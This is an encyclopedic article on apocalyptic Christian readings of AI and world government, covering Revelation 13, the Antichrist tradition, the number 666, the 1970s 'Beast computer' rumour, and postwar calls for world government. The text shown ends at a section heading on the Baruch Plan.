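# Apocalyptic and religious readings of artificial general intelligence, from the Beast of Revelation to AI world government

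## What Revelation says about the Beast and how it is read

Apocalyptic readings of artificial intelligence (AI) interpret the technology, or the people who build and fear it, through Jewish and Christian teaching about the end of the world (eschatology). The most common readings draw on the Book of Revelation, the last book of the Bible, in which a monstrous ruler, the Beast, governs every nation, a statue speaks, and nobody can trade without a mark on the hand or forehead. Some Christians have linked these images to computers since the 1970s, and many more have linked them to AI since 2023. Two other arguments use the same vocabulary. Some scholars and critics argue that secular predictions of salvation or doom through AI repeat an old religious pattern, and the investor Peter Thiel argues that fear of an AI catastrophe could produce the world state of the Antichrist, the last great enemy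 of Christ.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Writers set the bar differently (an average person or an expert, some jobs or nearly all), so they can disagree on whether a system is AGI even when they agree on everything it does. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if most people survived it. This is relevant here because the chapter of Revelation that matters most to this subject is about a tyranny.

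### The book and its ending

The Book of Revelation takes its title from its first word, the Greek *apokalypsis*, which means an unveiling, whereas "apocalypse" in everyday English means a catastrophe. The author, who calls himself John, reports visions that show him what lies behind events on earth and where they lead. He addresses seven churches in the Roman province of Asia, now western Turkey. The introduction to *The Book of Revelation* in the annotated Bible of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) dates the finished book to near the end of the reign of Domitian, emperor from 81 to 96. Irenaeus, a bishop of Lyon in the late second century, gives the same date in *Against Heresies (Book V, Chapter 30)* and adds that this was almost within his own time. A minority of interpreters prefers a date before 70, when the Romans destroyed the Jerusalem Temple.

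Disasters fill the middle of Revelation, in series of seals, trumpets and plagues. But the story continues past the fall of "Babylon" and the defeat of the Beast, whom Christ throws into a lake of fire, to a new heaven and a new earth without death or mourning. A believer can therefore long for the apocalypse as well as dread it. Human extinction, as existential risk researchers use the term, has nothing after it, so two people who both speak of an AI apocalypse may have different endings in mind.

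### Revelation 13

In the previous chapter, a dragon, whom John identifies as Satan, loses a war in heaven and goes off to fight the faithful on earth. In USCCB's annotated translation, *Revelation*, this chapter opens with a beast coming out of the sea with seven heads and ten horns. It looks like a leopard with a bear's feet and a lion's mouth, animals John takes from the Book of Daniel, an older Jewish work in which four beasts represent four kingdoms. The dragon gives the beast its own power and throne. One of the beast's heads seems to have been mortally wounded, but the wound heals, and the whole world follows the beast in fascination. People worship it and ask who could fight it.

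The Beast rules for a fixed term of forty-two months, during which it blasphemes God, makes war on "the holy ones" and defeats them, and has authority over "every tribe, people, tongue, and nation". Everyone on earth worships it except those whose names are written in the book of life. John asks Christians for endurance rather than armed resistance. The length of the term is probably symbolic. Just (2014), a Jesuit biblical scholar, explains in a handout on Revelation that forty-two months equal three and a half years, or 1,260 days, and that three and a half signifies incompleteness because it is half of seven.

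Later writers found a world government in chapter 13, where the beast gets its authority from the dragon and holds it by war and worship. There is no treaty or council of nations in the chapter. Chapter 17 comes closer to one, since ten kings there agree to hand their power to the beast.

Then another beast comes up out of the earth. It has two horns like a lamb's but speaks like a dragon. It wields the sea beast's authority on its behalf, makes people worship the sea beast, and deceives them with signs, including fire from heaven. It tells the inhabitants of the earth to make an image of the sea beast, then breathes life into the image so that it can speak. Those who refuse to worship die. The translators put "could" in square brackets in the clause about the killing to signal a doubtful Greek text, so it is not wholly clear whether the image or its maker orders the deaths.

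The beast from the earth also forces everyone, "small and great, rich and poor, free and slave", to take a mark on the right hand or the forehead, and nobody can buy or sell without it. The mark is the sea beast's name or the number of its name, 666. Readers often conflate the sea beast who rules, the earth beast who acts as its propagandist, the speaking image and the mark, but the text keeps them separate, and the earth beast controls trade, not the image.

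John's first readers would have recognised much of this. According to the bishops' notes, the sea beast is the Roman Empire, its heads are emperors, and the blasphemous names are the divine titles that emperors took. The healed wound may allude to a popular legend that Nero, who stabbed himself in the throat in 68, would come back and rule again. Bible Study Tools' *Revelation 13 Study Notes* points out that statues of gods and emperors were ordinary objects in these cities, and that this one is strange because it comes to life. The statue also has a Jewish model in Daniel 3, where the king of Babylon orders everyone to bow to a golden statue or be burned.

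The mark also has a plausible Roman setting. Ancient Faith's Orthodox Christian commentary *Revelation 13:14-18* describes Christians who would not burn incense to the *genius*, or guardian spirit, of Caesar. They were at least shut out of trade guilds and civic life, and at worst faced execution. Other interpreters connect the mark with coins, which bore the emperor's head and passed through every buyer's hand. Within Revelation itself, the mark imitates the seal that God's servants receive on their foreheads in chapter 7. The Roman setting is an imperfect fit, since historians know of no Roman law that required a stamp on the body for trade, and many now doubt that Domitian persecuted Christians as systematically as older accounts claim. On a Roman reading, John describes uneven local pressure as a total system.

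### The Antichrist, the lawless one and the restrainer

The word "antichrist" does not occur in Revelation. It appears in two short letters that tradition attributes to the same John. In USCCB's *1 John*, the writer tells his readers that they have heard an antichrist is coming, and that "many antichrists have appeared." These are people who have left the community, and the writer defines the antichrist as whoever denies that Jesus is the Christ. The parallel verse in USCCB's *2 John* applies the word to people who deny that Jesus Christ came in the flesh. The New Testament's antichrists are therefore false teachers, not rulers.

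A figure much closer to a tyrant appears in 2 Thessalonians, a letter in the name of the apostle Paul to Christians in the Greek city of Thessalonica. Some of them believed that the day of the Lord had already come. According to the letter, a great falling away from faith must happen first, and a "lawless one" (older translations have "man of sin") must appear, who takes a seat in God's temple, claims to be a god and deceives people with false wonders. Something restrains him for now, but after he appears Jesus will kill him with the breath of his mouth.

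The Greek for the restrainer is *katechon*. Paul uses the word once in the neuter, for a thing, and once in the masculine, for a person, and he reminds his readers that they know what he means. Later readers have not been sure, and the notes to the Vatican's *New American Bible* (2002) list several candidates. Traditionally the thing was the Roman Empire and the person its emperor, who together held back chaos. Other interpreters think of angelic powers, perhaps the archangel Michael. A more recent proposal is that the preaching of the gospel holds back the end, which would make Paul himself the restrainer. On another view the word means "the seizing power", a religious frenzy that had taken hold of the congregation, and the passage contains no restrainer. Any political theory that rests on the *katechon* has to choose among these readings with very little evidence. The traditional reading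 also fits poorly with Revelation, because the Roman Empire is usually read as the Beast there.

Christian writers soon made one person out of these figures. Issues, Etc.'s *History of Chief Views About the Antichrist* (2024), which a Lutheran radio programme compiled with the help of the historian Bernard McGinn's work, cites the *Didache*, a church manual of the late first century, for a coming "Deceiver of the World". The decisive step is easiest to follow in Irenaeus's *Against Heresies*. In an argument about the unity of scripture (Book V, Chapter 25), Irenaeus identifies Paul's man of sin with the "little horn" of Daniel 7, a king who overthrows three others and speaks against God, and with the rival in John's Gospel who, Jesus warns, will come "in his own name". In Chapter 28, he quotes Revelation 13 nearly whole as a description of this man's coming, and calls the beast from the earth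 his armour-bearer. Irenaeus's Antichrist is thus a single man who sits in a temple in Jerusalem and reigns over the earth for three and a half years.

No biblical author describes this composite figure. Irenaeus and writers like him inferred it, though he had real overlaps to work with (the blasphemy, the false wonders, the shared debt to Daniel). In *The Antichrist*, the historian of religion Philip Almond suggests why Christians wanted such a figure. In his account, Christ had overcome evil, yet evil went on, and Christians had expected him back soon, yet he had not come. A final enemy still to appear explained both. Around 950 a monk, Adso of Montier-en-Der, wrote what Almond's *The Origins of the Antichrist Tradition* (2020) treats as the Antichrist's first biography. Adso described a tyrant who would attack the church from outside. Followers of the twelfth-century abbot Joachim of Fiore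 later expected a deceiver inside the church, a false pope, and the two portraits became rivals.

Irenaeus also applied to the Antichrist a verse from Paul's earlier letter to the Thessalonians, taking it to describe the mood in which the world would meet him. Paul writes that the day of the Lord will come like a thief: "When people are saying, 'Peace and security,' then sudden disaster comes upon them" (USCCB, *1 Thessalonians*). Many English Bibles have "peace and safety". The verse mentions no Antichrist and no government. Fowler (2023), in *1 Thessalonians 5:3*, a scholarly note on the phrase, thinks Paul is probably turning a Roman slogan against its users. Tacitus and Josephus use similar pairs of words for the benefits of Roman rule, and Thessalonica was a loyal city with an active cult of the emperors. She finds it feasible but less likely that Paul is answering Epicurean philosophers,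 who prized the security of a quiet life among friends. Paul may also have had in mind Jeremiah's complaint about people who cry peace when there is no peace. The association with the Antichrist has lasted, and it makes some Christians suspicious of promises of safety in a way that Paul's sentence alone hardly requires.

### Four schools of reading

Interpreters of Revelation disagree first about when its events happen. They fall into roughly four schools, though many borrow from more than one.

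Preterists, from the Latin for "past", hold that John wrote about the Rome of his own day. Most academic scholars read chapter 13 this way, as do the Catholic bishops in their notes. Some preterists also match details to history, noting that Nero's persecution of Christians lasted about forty-two months, from 64 to his death in June 68. The view's strength is that the seven churches could have understood the letter. The ending is harder to explain, because Rome did not fall to an army from heaven, and it later became Christian. Many who read chapter 13 as history still place the last judgment in the future.

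Historicists read Revelation as a chart of the church's whole history, and usually place themselves near its end. This was the standard Protestant reading for centuries. Martin Luther, John Calvin and Isaac Newton all favoured it, and its adherents usually identified the Beast with the papacy. Seventh-day Adventists still read the book this way. They interpret the image of the beast as a future alliance of Protestant churches with Rome, and the mark as a universal law enforcing Sunday worship. Historicists have to revise their reading whenever history takes an unexpected turn, which may be why it has lost most of its academic support.

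Futurists, who in a broad sense include Irenaeus, expect most of the book, including chapter 13, to happen shortly before Christ returns. The most important modern form is dispensationalism, a Protestant system whose followers expect a literal rapture of believers to heaven, a seven-year tribulation and an individual Antichrist. It reached a mass readership through American paperbacks in the twentieth century. In the dispensationalist account, as its critic David Bumgardner summarises it in an opinion piece for Baptist News Global (2025), the Antichrist seems to die and rise again, the world adores him, and he gains complete control. Bumgardner writes that, if he were a dispensationalist, Donald Trump and Elon Musk would be his prime candidates. He also recalls that the pastor Robert Jeffress once said Barack Obama was paving the way for the Antichrist. Bumgardner means to embarrass Trump's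 evangelical supporters, but his examples also show a weakness of the method, because interpreters can nearly always make a powerful contemporary fit.

Idealists, the remaining school, read the visions as symbols of a struggle that recurs in every age. Augustine, the North African bishop who died in 430, gave this approach much of its authority. Revelation 20 describes an angel binding Satan for a thousand years, and according to Almond, Augustine argued that this had already happened through Christ's life, death and resurrection. But Augustine did not treat everything as symbol, since he still expected Satan's release at the end of history. The usual objection to a purely symbolic reading is that John includes clues that seem to point to a particular person.

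A Christian's school of interpretation determines much of what they can say about AI. A futurist can expect a machine to literally be the Beast's speaking image. A strict preterist believes the image was a statue in Asia Minor, so AI can at most resemble it. An idealist can call a technology, company or state beastlike without predicting anything.

### The number as a test case

John ends the chapter by saying that anyone with understanding can calculate the beast's number, because it stands for a person, and that the number is 666. Greek and Hebrew writers used letters as numerals, so every name had a total. Enter the Bible's *Revelation 13:18*, a commentary for general readers, gives the example of Jesus, whose name in Greek adds up to 888. Working out a name from its total is much harder than adding up a name, because a great many names share any given total. Ancient authors who set such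 puzzles usually supplied other hints.

The leading solution to the number of the Beast, 666, is the name Nero Caesar written in Hebrew letters. Hebrew script leaves out most vowels, so the letters are N-R-W-N Q-S-R, where the W stands for the long "o".

| Form of the name | Letter values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| From Greek, *Neron Kaisar* | 50 + 200 + 6 + 50 + 100 + 60 + 200 | 666 |
| From Latin, *Nero Caesar* | 50 + 200 + 6 + 100 + 60 + 200 | 616 |

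The second row shows why so many scholars accept the solution. A few manuscripts give the beast's number as 616, including Papyrus 115, the oldest known copy of the verse, from about 275. Dropping the final N of *Neron*, worth 50, changes 666 to 616, so Nero's name accounts for both readings. It also fits the chapter's description of a persecutor with a healed wound, since Nero persecuted Christians and was supposed to return from the dead.

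The Nero reading faces several objections. The usual Hebrew spelling of "Caesar" has an extra letter worth 10, which would give 676, although an Aramaic document from Nero's second year, found near the Dead Sea, supports the shorter spelling. John's readers spoke Greek and would have had to calculate in another alphabet. The variant 616 may also be a copying error. Irenaeus knew of it and thought copyists had mistaken the Greek letter for 60 for the letter for 10. The most serious objection is that Irenaeus, who wrote within a century of the book and claimed to draw on people who had met John, never mentions Nero. He instead suggests three Greek words that each add up to 666: Evanthas; Lateinos, "the Latin", meaning Rome (30 + 1 + 300 + 5 + 10 + 50 + 70 + 200); and Teitan, or Titan, his favourite. Scholars began to argue for Nero in print only in the 1830s.

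The calculation makes it probable that John had Nero in mind, which supports the preterists on what the chapter first meant but does not refute the other schools. The Calvinist notes in Bible Gateway's *ESV Reformation Study Bible* say that the number may designate a later figure who imitates Nero's godlessness, but also that it may have no meaning beyond its link with Nero. Enter the Bible treats Nero as a type, so wherever oppression like his recurs, one can say that it is Nero again.

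A name adding up to 666 proves very little by itself, because an interpreter who can choose the language, spelling and title can get 666 from many names. In 1602 the Protestant Andreas Helwig got it by adding up the Roman numerals in *Vicarius Filii Dei* ("Vicar of the Son of God"), which he took to be a title of the pope. Nero's case is stronger only because the rest of the chapter fits him too. Irenaeus had seen the problem, and he thought a wrong guess was both foolish and dangerous, because people who had settled on a name would fail to recognise the Antichrist when he came with a different one. He wrote that it was "more certain, and less hazardous" to wait for the prophecy to come true.

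## How the Antichrist became a world state and the Beast a computer, 1900–1999

Irenaeus described the Antichrist as a blaspheming king who would defeat other kings. Over the twentieth century, many Christians who still expected an Antichrist came to imagine him as a popular statesman who would end war and hunger before demanding worship. From the 1970s, they also imagined the mark of the Beast as a number in a computer. The clearest early portraits of the statesman are in two works of fiction, one by a Russian philosopher and one by an English priest.

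### The Antichrist as benefactor

Vladimir Solovyov published his tale of the Antichrist in 1900, the year he died. It appeared in English in 1915 as *A Story of Anti-Christ*. In the story, Europe throws off a long occupation by an Asian empire (a common racial fear of the time) and forms a United States of Europe in the twenty-first century. The Antichrist is a brilliant and generous man of thirty-three who believes in God but loves only himself. He regards Christ as his forerunner, thinks Christ divided people by teaching good and evil, and plans to unite them by giving everyone what they need.

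He waits three years for a sign from heaven but receives none. Then it occurs to him that Christ may be alive and that he would have to kneel before Christ, and he throws himself off a cliff in hatred and despair. Some force hurls him back. A voice as flat as a gramophone's calls him its son and offers him help without asking for obedience. The next day he starts to write *The Open Way to the Universal Peace and Well-being*, a book in which every reader finds their own opinions confirmed. Some devout readers ask why it never mentions Christ. Others answer that the omission is for the best, since people have so often misused sacred things.

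The Freemasons who run the European union fear that party strife will break it up, so they make the Antichrist president for life, and an enthusiastic congress then makes him emperor. He announces that the world now has a power stronger than all others combined, and that nobody may say "war" when he says "peace". Parties in America and elsewhere force their governments to join him, and a small army subdues the rest. Within a year he rules the world, and in the second year he abolishes hunger. He is a vegetarian and bans experiments on live animals. A magician, Apollonius, then joins his court and entertains the public with miracles, including fire from heaven, which makes Apollonius the counterpart of Revelation's beast from the earth.

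The emperor calls the Christians to a council in Jerusalem and asks them to accept him as their leader. He offers the Catholics a restored papacy, the Orthodox a museum of Christian antiquities, and the Protestants an institute for biblical research with one and a half million marks a year. Most accept. Elder John, who leads the Orthodox minority that holds out, replies that Christians value Christ himself above all. He asks the emperor to confess that Jesus Christ came in the flesh and will come again, a test taken from the New Testament letters of John. The emperor cannot answer, and Elder John calls him the Antichrist. Lightning kills John and then Pope Peter II, and the few remaining Christians go into the desert, where both men come back to life. At the end, the Jews, who had accepted the emperor as their Messiah, revolt against him. The earth swallows him and his army, and Christ returns.

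Solovyov had spent years working for universal peace and the reunion of the churches, and the emperor shares much of his programme, so the tale does not treat world peace as evil. According to the introduction to Christianity Today's *A Short Story of Antichrist* (1965), which brought the tale to American evangelicals as a cover story, Solovyov's target is Leo Tolstoy's teaching that Christians should not resist evil. The emperor's offence is to put himself in Christ's place. His world state matters to the plot mainly because dissenters cannot escape it. Once he has turned against the Christians, he can ban them from every town on earth.

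Robert Hugh Benson, a Catholic convert and priest whose father had been Archbishop of Canterbury, set his novel *Lord of the World* (1907) about a century in the future. Most people have given up belief in God for a religion of humanity, euthanasia is legal, and Catholicism survives mainly in Italy and Ireland. The East has been preparing for years to invade Europe. Julian Felsenburgh, a little-known American, travels from crowd to crowd, speaks to each in its own language, and averts the war. Grateful Europeans make him president of Europe, and he soon rules the world.

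A crowd hails Felsenburgh as "Lord and God" in a chapter reprinted in Inside the Vatican's *The Immorality of Forgiveness*. After some Catholics plot to blow up Westminster Abbey, a fleet of aircraft destroys Rome, and the state later makes it a capital crime to refuse to profess the new religion. Percy Franklin, an English priest who looks exactly like Felsenburgh, becomes pope in hiding at Nazareth. Felsenburgh's fleet is on its way to kill him when the world ends. Benson explained in the preface to a later novel, *The Dawn of All*, that in the earlier book he had sketched what might reasonably be expected in a hundred years if present trends continued. He was extrapolating from the secular politics of his day rather than interpreting Revelation.

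In Revelation 13, the nations are in awe of the Beast and ask who could fight it. In Solovyov's and Benson's books, people tired of war are instead grateful to the Antichrist, which makes his rise to power plausible. Peter Thiel has since drawn on both books. Neither Solovyov nor Benson was a dispensationalist, though, and American prophecy teachers arrived at a similar figure largely independently.

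### A revived Roman Empire

The fourth beast in Daniel has ten horns that represent ten kings. Dispensationalists identify this beast with Rome and connect it with the ten kings of Revelation 17. Since the old empire never took that form, they expect a new one, a confederacy of ten nations under the Antichrist. They also read Daniel 9:27, in which a ruler makes a covenant for one "week" and breaks it halfway through, as predicting a seven-year treaty between the Antichrist and Israel. This interpretation therefore required a European federation and a Jewish state, neither of which existed in 1900.

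Many dispensationalists saw the League of Nations, founded in 1920, as a first step towards the revived Roman Empire they expected the Antichrist to rule, and some campaigned against American membership. The League failed, and the United Nations, founded in 1945, took its place in their readings of prophecy, while secular campaigners were calling for a true world government. Israel declared independence in 1948, which many dispensationalists took as a fulfilment of the prophecy that the Jews would return to their land. In 1957 six countries signed the founding treaty of the European Economic Community, or Common Market, in Rome.

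The folklorist Alexander Panchenko's *The Beast Computer in Brussels* (2017) relies on Paul Boyer's *When Time Shall Be No More* (1992), the standard account of modern American prophecy belief. Boyer found that prophecy writers treated the European Community as the new Roman Empire, and that some saw it as the ten-horned beast itself. They watched its membership closely. Four applicants signed treaties in 1972 that would have brought the number to ten, but Norway's voters refused to join. Greece became the tenth member in 1981. A news item headed "The Troublesome Ten", in Christianity Today's *Morris Cerullo Crusade*, describes the interest of students of prophecy in a ten-member Community.

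Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, ending a five-year exact match with prophecy, and by 1995 there were fifteen members. Some interpreters then took the ten kings to be rulers of ten regions covering the whole world, rather than of Europe alone. The *Left Behind* novels, which the evangelical writers Tim LaHaye and Jerry Jenkins began to publish in 1995, use this version. In them, the Antichrist is a charming Romanian politician who takes over the United Nations, persuades governments to disarm and appoints regional rulers.

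### Hal Lindsey

Hal Lindsey, an American evangelist, combined this scheme with the news in *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), one of the best-selling American books of the decade. He called the return of the Jews to Israel the most important sign. He predicted that Russia, which he identified with Ezekiel's "Gog", and an Arab and African alliance led by Egypt would invade Israel, that China would field 200 million soldiers, and that the European Community would become the new Rome under the Antichrist. He suggested that all this could happen within about forty years, the length of a biblical generation, of Israel's founding in 1948, or by about 1988.

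Computers play a small part in the book. Lindsey mentions people who use them to forecast the future, and recommends the Hebrew prophets instead. But he thought it plausible that a society already numbering its citizens would one day give each of them a single number for all purchases and credit. This made the mark of the Beast seem like something banks could create. Earlier readers had needed a miracle or an enormous police force to explain how one ruler could control every sale in the world.

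Some of the sharpest criticism came from fellow evangelicals. *Refiner's Fire* (1978), a review in Christianity Today of the film of Lindsey's book, objected that the film mixed computer banks, peace pacts and ten-nation confederacies with scripture so thoroughly that ordinary viewers could not separate them, and that it moved too fast for anyone to assess its statistics. The critic worried even more about despair, because an audience that believes it has at most twenty-five years left has little reason to share food and technology with starving countries, although sharing could prevent the famines that the film treated as signs of the end.

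Lindsey endorsed the rule that interpreters should take scripture literally wherever the plain sense makes sense, but a critic writing for Patheos, a religion website, points out that he applied it selectively. The critic cites the New Testament scholar N. T. Wright, who reads falling stars and darkened suns in the Bible as figures of speech for political upheaval. Lindsey could take "two hundred million" as an exact count of soldiers and still treat other images as first-century descriptions of modern weapons. The texts do not mention Russia, the Common Market or computers, so a plain reading could not have led Lindsey to them.

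### The computer in Brussels

In the mid-1970s American Christians began to hear that the Beast already existed. In the most widely copied version of the story, a Dr Hanrick Eldeman, chief analyst of the Common Market, unveils a computer called "the Beast" at a crisis meeting in Brussels in early 1974. The computer fills three storeys of the headquarters and programs itself. It will assign everyone on earth a number, made up of three groups of six digits, for all buying and selling. A laser will tattoo the number invisibly on the forehead or the back of the hand.

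The number makes little technical sense, since ten digits would have been enough for the four billion people then alive, and eighteen provide about 250 million numbers for each of them. It has eighteen digits because that makes three sixes. The setting was better chosen. In November 1973, after the Arab-Israeli war and the start of the oil crisis, the Common Market's foreign ministers met in Brussels and called on Israel to withdraw from occupied land. Panchenko argues that these events matched what evangelicals already expected of Europe and the Middle East.

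Accounts of the rumour's origin differ. Panchenko traces the standard version to a 1975 broadcast by the Southwest Radio Church, an evangelical programme in Oklahoma City, probably by the pastors David Webber and Noah Hutchings. *The Beast Computer of Brussels*, an abstract published by the Society for the Scientific Study of Religion, gives an earlier source, a fifty-minute film called *The Rapture* that the Pentecostal preacher David Wilkerson produced in 1972. The film featured laser tattoos and a giant computer in Brussels called the Beast. Within months, evangelical networks were reporting the computer as fact.

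According to *“The Beast,” a supercomputer in Belgium*, an article on the fact-checking website TruthOrFiction, *Christian Life* magazine printed the story as news in August 1976. Three months later it received a letter from the Christian author Joe Musser, who said he had invented the computer for a novel and for the screenplay of Wilkerson's film, and had watched people pass it on as truth for three years. The film's promoters had printed mock newspapers with realistic reports of the rapture and the computer, and had identified them as fiction only in small print by the copyright notice.

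The computer was almost certainly fiction before anyone reported it as fact, because the film is older than the broadcast and Musser's "three years" fits its date. Panchenko calls the Musser story a false trail because he could find no evidence for it. He may be right to doubt that Musser was the sole inventor, since that claim rests on Musser's own letter. The 1974 meeting and Dr Eldeman must be later additions, and nobody seems to have traced a real official of that name.

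The rumour kept spreading for decades after it was exposed. Panchenko follows it to Greece, where the monk Paisios of Mount Athos wrote in 1987 that the Beast in Brussels had nearly swallowed up all countries, and that identity cards would prepare people for laser marks. Greek Orthodox activists later opposed new identity cards under Europe's Schengen border treaty as marks of the Antichrist. In Russia, where translations spread widely around 1991, the rumour helped start protests against bar codes, electronic passports and taxpayer numbers, which church leaders had to address at the highest level. Some Russian versions added a Jewish conspiracy, although the American originals had come from strong supporters of Israel.

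### Cards, bar codes and chips

*When Your Money Fails* (1981), by Mary Stewart Relfe, a Christian writer from Alabama, spread the rumour abroad. Relfe expected debit cards and international banking to enslave mankind, and she listed the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization among the signs of the Antichrist's coming reign. She wrote that the "little" Beast of Brussels was already giving way to a larger one in Luxembourg. She also found 666 on floor tiles, shirt labels and payroll checks. In *Having a Devil of a Time with 666 Lore*, a 1990 Deseret News column, the folklorist Jan Harold Brunvand says his favourite passage is the one on a moon landing, where Relfe points out that "Apollo" has six letters, the trip lasted six days, and the moon has a sixth of the earth's gravity.

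A shop in Ohio first scanned a bar code on a product, a packet of chewing gum, in June 1974. The belief that bar codes contain 666 comes from the guide lines in grocery codes. A pair of thin lines at each end and another in the middle mark where the digits start and stop. In the right half of the code, the pattern for the digit 6 also begins with two thin lines, so the three pairs can look like three sixes, but the scanner does not treat them as digits.

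By the late 1980s, people were starting to imagine the mark as an implant instead of a tattoo. Brunvand had heard that the Swedish government had put microchips with three six-digit numbers under some citizens' skin. The story used the same number as the Brussels rumour and had no better evidence. A chip under the skin became the usual form of the mark in Christian end-times fiction, including *Left Behind*. These novels imagine new laws and a new ruler, but an essay in the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons observes that nearly all their technology already existed, and that the chip may have been within reach.

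### Who believed it, and why

Boyer pictured prophecy belief as concentric circles. At the centre, a small core of devotees studies the charts and debates the order of events. A far larger group around them believes that the Bible foretells the future but is vague about how. The outermost circle is made up of largely secular people who take an interest when a crisis makes prophecy seem relevant. The rumour about Brussels suited the outer circles because it required no knowledge of the Book of Daniel.

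The theologian Michael Christensen, in *Antichrist or Armageddon?*, remembers the prophecy sermons and films of his evangelical youth as terrifying but also comforting, since the faithful few might escape. He writes that many like him had given up such speculation by 2000. His experience was not universal, since a *Left Behind* novel was on the *New York Times* bestseller list in 1999. *The fictional Antichrist*, a review in the evangelical magazine WORLD, linked the novel's success to the approach of the year 2000, when many people also feared that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits.

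Panchenko thinks the rumour spread because it stirred fears, shared by many communities, of anonymity, lost status and outside control over one's own body. This helps to explain how the same story could serve both pro-Israel Americans and antisemitic Russians. Russian peasants had already refused vaccination as the mark of the Antichrist in the nineteenth century. Panchenko's explanation does not settle whether the rumour was true, however, and people had better reason to fear outside control than to fear 666.

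### The failed candidates

Interpreters in every generation have also tried to name the Antichrist. *Slouching Toward Silicon Valley?* (2026), an article from the Catholic media organisation Word on Fire, lists Muhammad, Martin Luther, Peter the Great and Friedrich Nietzsche among those named. Here are some of the political figures who have been named.

| Candidate | Grounds for suspicion | Outcome |
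|---|---|---|
| Napoleon | A conquering emperor, born of a revolution against the church | Lost his throne; died in exile in 1821 |
| Benito Mussolini | Ruled from Rome and talked of reviving its empire | Partisans shot him in 1945 |
| Franklin Roosevelt | Won just over 666 votes on the first ballot at the 1932 Democratic convention; some saw the emblem of his recovery programme as a forerunner of the mark | Died in office in 1945 |
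| Anwar Sadat | Relfe's choice: he reopened the Suez Canal from a warship numbered 666 | Assassins shot him in October 1981, the year of her book |
| Ronald Wilson Reagan | Six letters in each of his names | Left office in 1989 |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | A mark on his head, like the Beast's wound, and talk of peace | Lost power with the Soviet Union in 1991 |

Many of these choices followed the interpreter's politics. According to Seen & Unseen's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, Britain's ruling elite cast Napoleon as the Antichrist and their own country as a new Israel, and in 1814 a London archdeacon called Christ "a true patriot" in a thanksgiving sermon. In *War and Peace*, Tolstoy mocked the arithmetic through his hero Pierre, who finds that "l'empereur Napoléon" adds up to 666 and wants his own name to do the same. Pierre tries his title and nationality, and reaches 666 only when he drops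 a letter that French grammar requires.

Interpreters rarely gave up the search when an identification failed. They could put a new man in the same role, or demote the old one to a forerunner, which John's "many antichrists" seemed to allow. They could also move the dates. After 1988 passed, a prophecy teacher could argue that a generation lasts longer than forty years, or start counting from 1967, when Israel captured the Old City of Jerusalem. The collapse of the Soviet Union did more damage to Lindsey's scheme because it removed the great power that was supposed to invade Israel. Prophecy writers paid more attention to Islam and to the "new world order" that President George H. W. Bush had proclaimed, which the broadcaster Pat Robertson attacked in his 1991 bestseller *The New World Order*.

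Each revision preserved the expectation by giving up a detail. This is reasonable when a belief has strong independent support, but here the matches with current events had been the main evidence that the end was near. If interpreters can replace every match that fails, the next match is very weak evidence. The long list of wrong names gives anyone who hears a new one good reason to expect another mistake, though it does not prove that no Antichrist will ever come. Moving from a person to a system, such as a bank network or a world government, makes the claim even harder to refute, because a person's death can no longer disprove it, as happened in 1945.

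### What was reasonable in the fear of a cashless economy

People with no interest in Revelation had similar fears. Harvey Matusow's *The Beast of Business* (1968), a half-comic manual for resisting computers, taught readers to demagnetise their cheques two years before Lindsey's book. The computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones made the case seriously in *Privacy* (2003). Personal records used to be sparse, temporary and limited to what somebody had personally observed. Computers made them abundant and permanent, and let strangers combine them. A cash purchase leaves little trace, but card payments record where a person was, what they could afford and, often, what they believed.

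The imaginary computer had a real counterpart in SWIFT, a network founded by a group of banks in 1973 and based near Brussels, which carries payment messages between banks worldwide. It does not number individuals or record their shopping, and nothing suggests that whoever started the rumour knew about it. But governments later used it to monitor money and shut people out. The United States searched its records for terrorist finance after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. There was therefore some sense in the suggestion by Simon Davies of the campaign group Privacy International, reported in Slashdot's *The Beast of Brussels* (2003), that a European computer of this general kind might have existed, though not one three storeys high.

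The prophecy writers were right that whoever controls the means of payment can exclude people from ordinary life, and they worried about this when many others saw only convenience. But they were wrong to think the number itself was the danger. In Revelation the mark is a sign of allegiance to a ruler whom people worship, and having a taxpayer number or a debit card doesn't require worshipping anyone. The Russian believers who thought the number was satanic could only demand its abolition, while a citizen who worries about the records can ask who may see them, how long anyone may keep them, and whether a person who loses access to an account can appeal.

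## World government as remedy and danger in the study of extinction, 1945–2019

While American prophecy teachers watched the United Nations for signs of the Antichrist's empire, some of the scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb complained that the organisation was too weak. They wanted a world government, or at least a world authority over atomic energy, because they expected rival states with atomic bombs to use them sooner or later. Philosophers who study human extinction later adopted both this argument and the objection that a government nobody can escape could itself be a catastrophe.

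### The atomic scientists' case

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill in May 1944, and Franklin Roosevelt that August, that the atomic bomb could start an arms race after the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the first attempts to govern the bomb, describes how the worry spread to scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. By the middle of 1945 they were also warning the government, and by the end of that year, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they had formed groups to campaign for "international control of atomic energy".

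According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, thought in September 1944 that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. A treaty against atomic weapons seemed to offer little protection, since a state that was losing a war could break it. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making the weapons, and that complete protection lay only in preventing war. Supporters of world government argued that this required a power above the states, which would stop them from fighting each other as a national government stops its provinces.

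Albert Einstein made this case in the *Atlantic Monthly* that November. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to hand all their military strength to a world government. Outside military affairs, it would intervene only where a minority was oppressing a majority. He admitted that he feared the tyranny of such a government, but he feared another war more. The philosopher Bertrand Russell went further in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1946. He wanted an international government with a monopoly of the major weapons, and he was willing to press the Soviet Union to join it even at the risk of war. Einstein's plan needed Soviet agreement, but four Soviet scientists told him in an open letter in 1947 that a world government would be a cover for American capitalism.

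### The Baruch Plan

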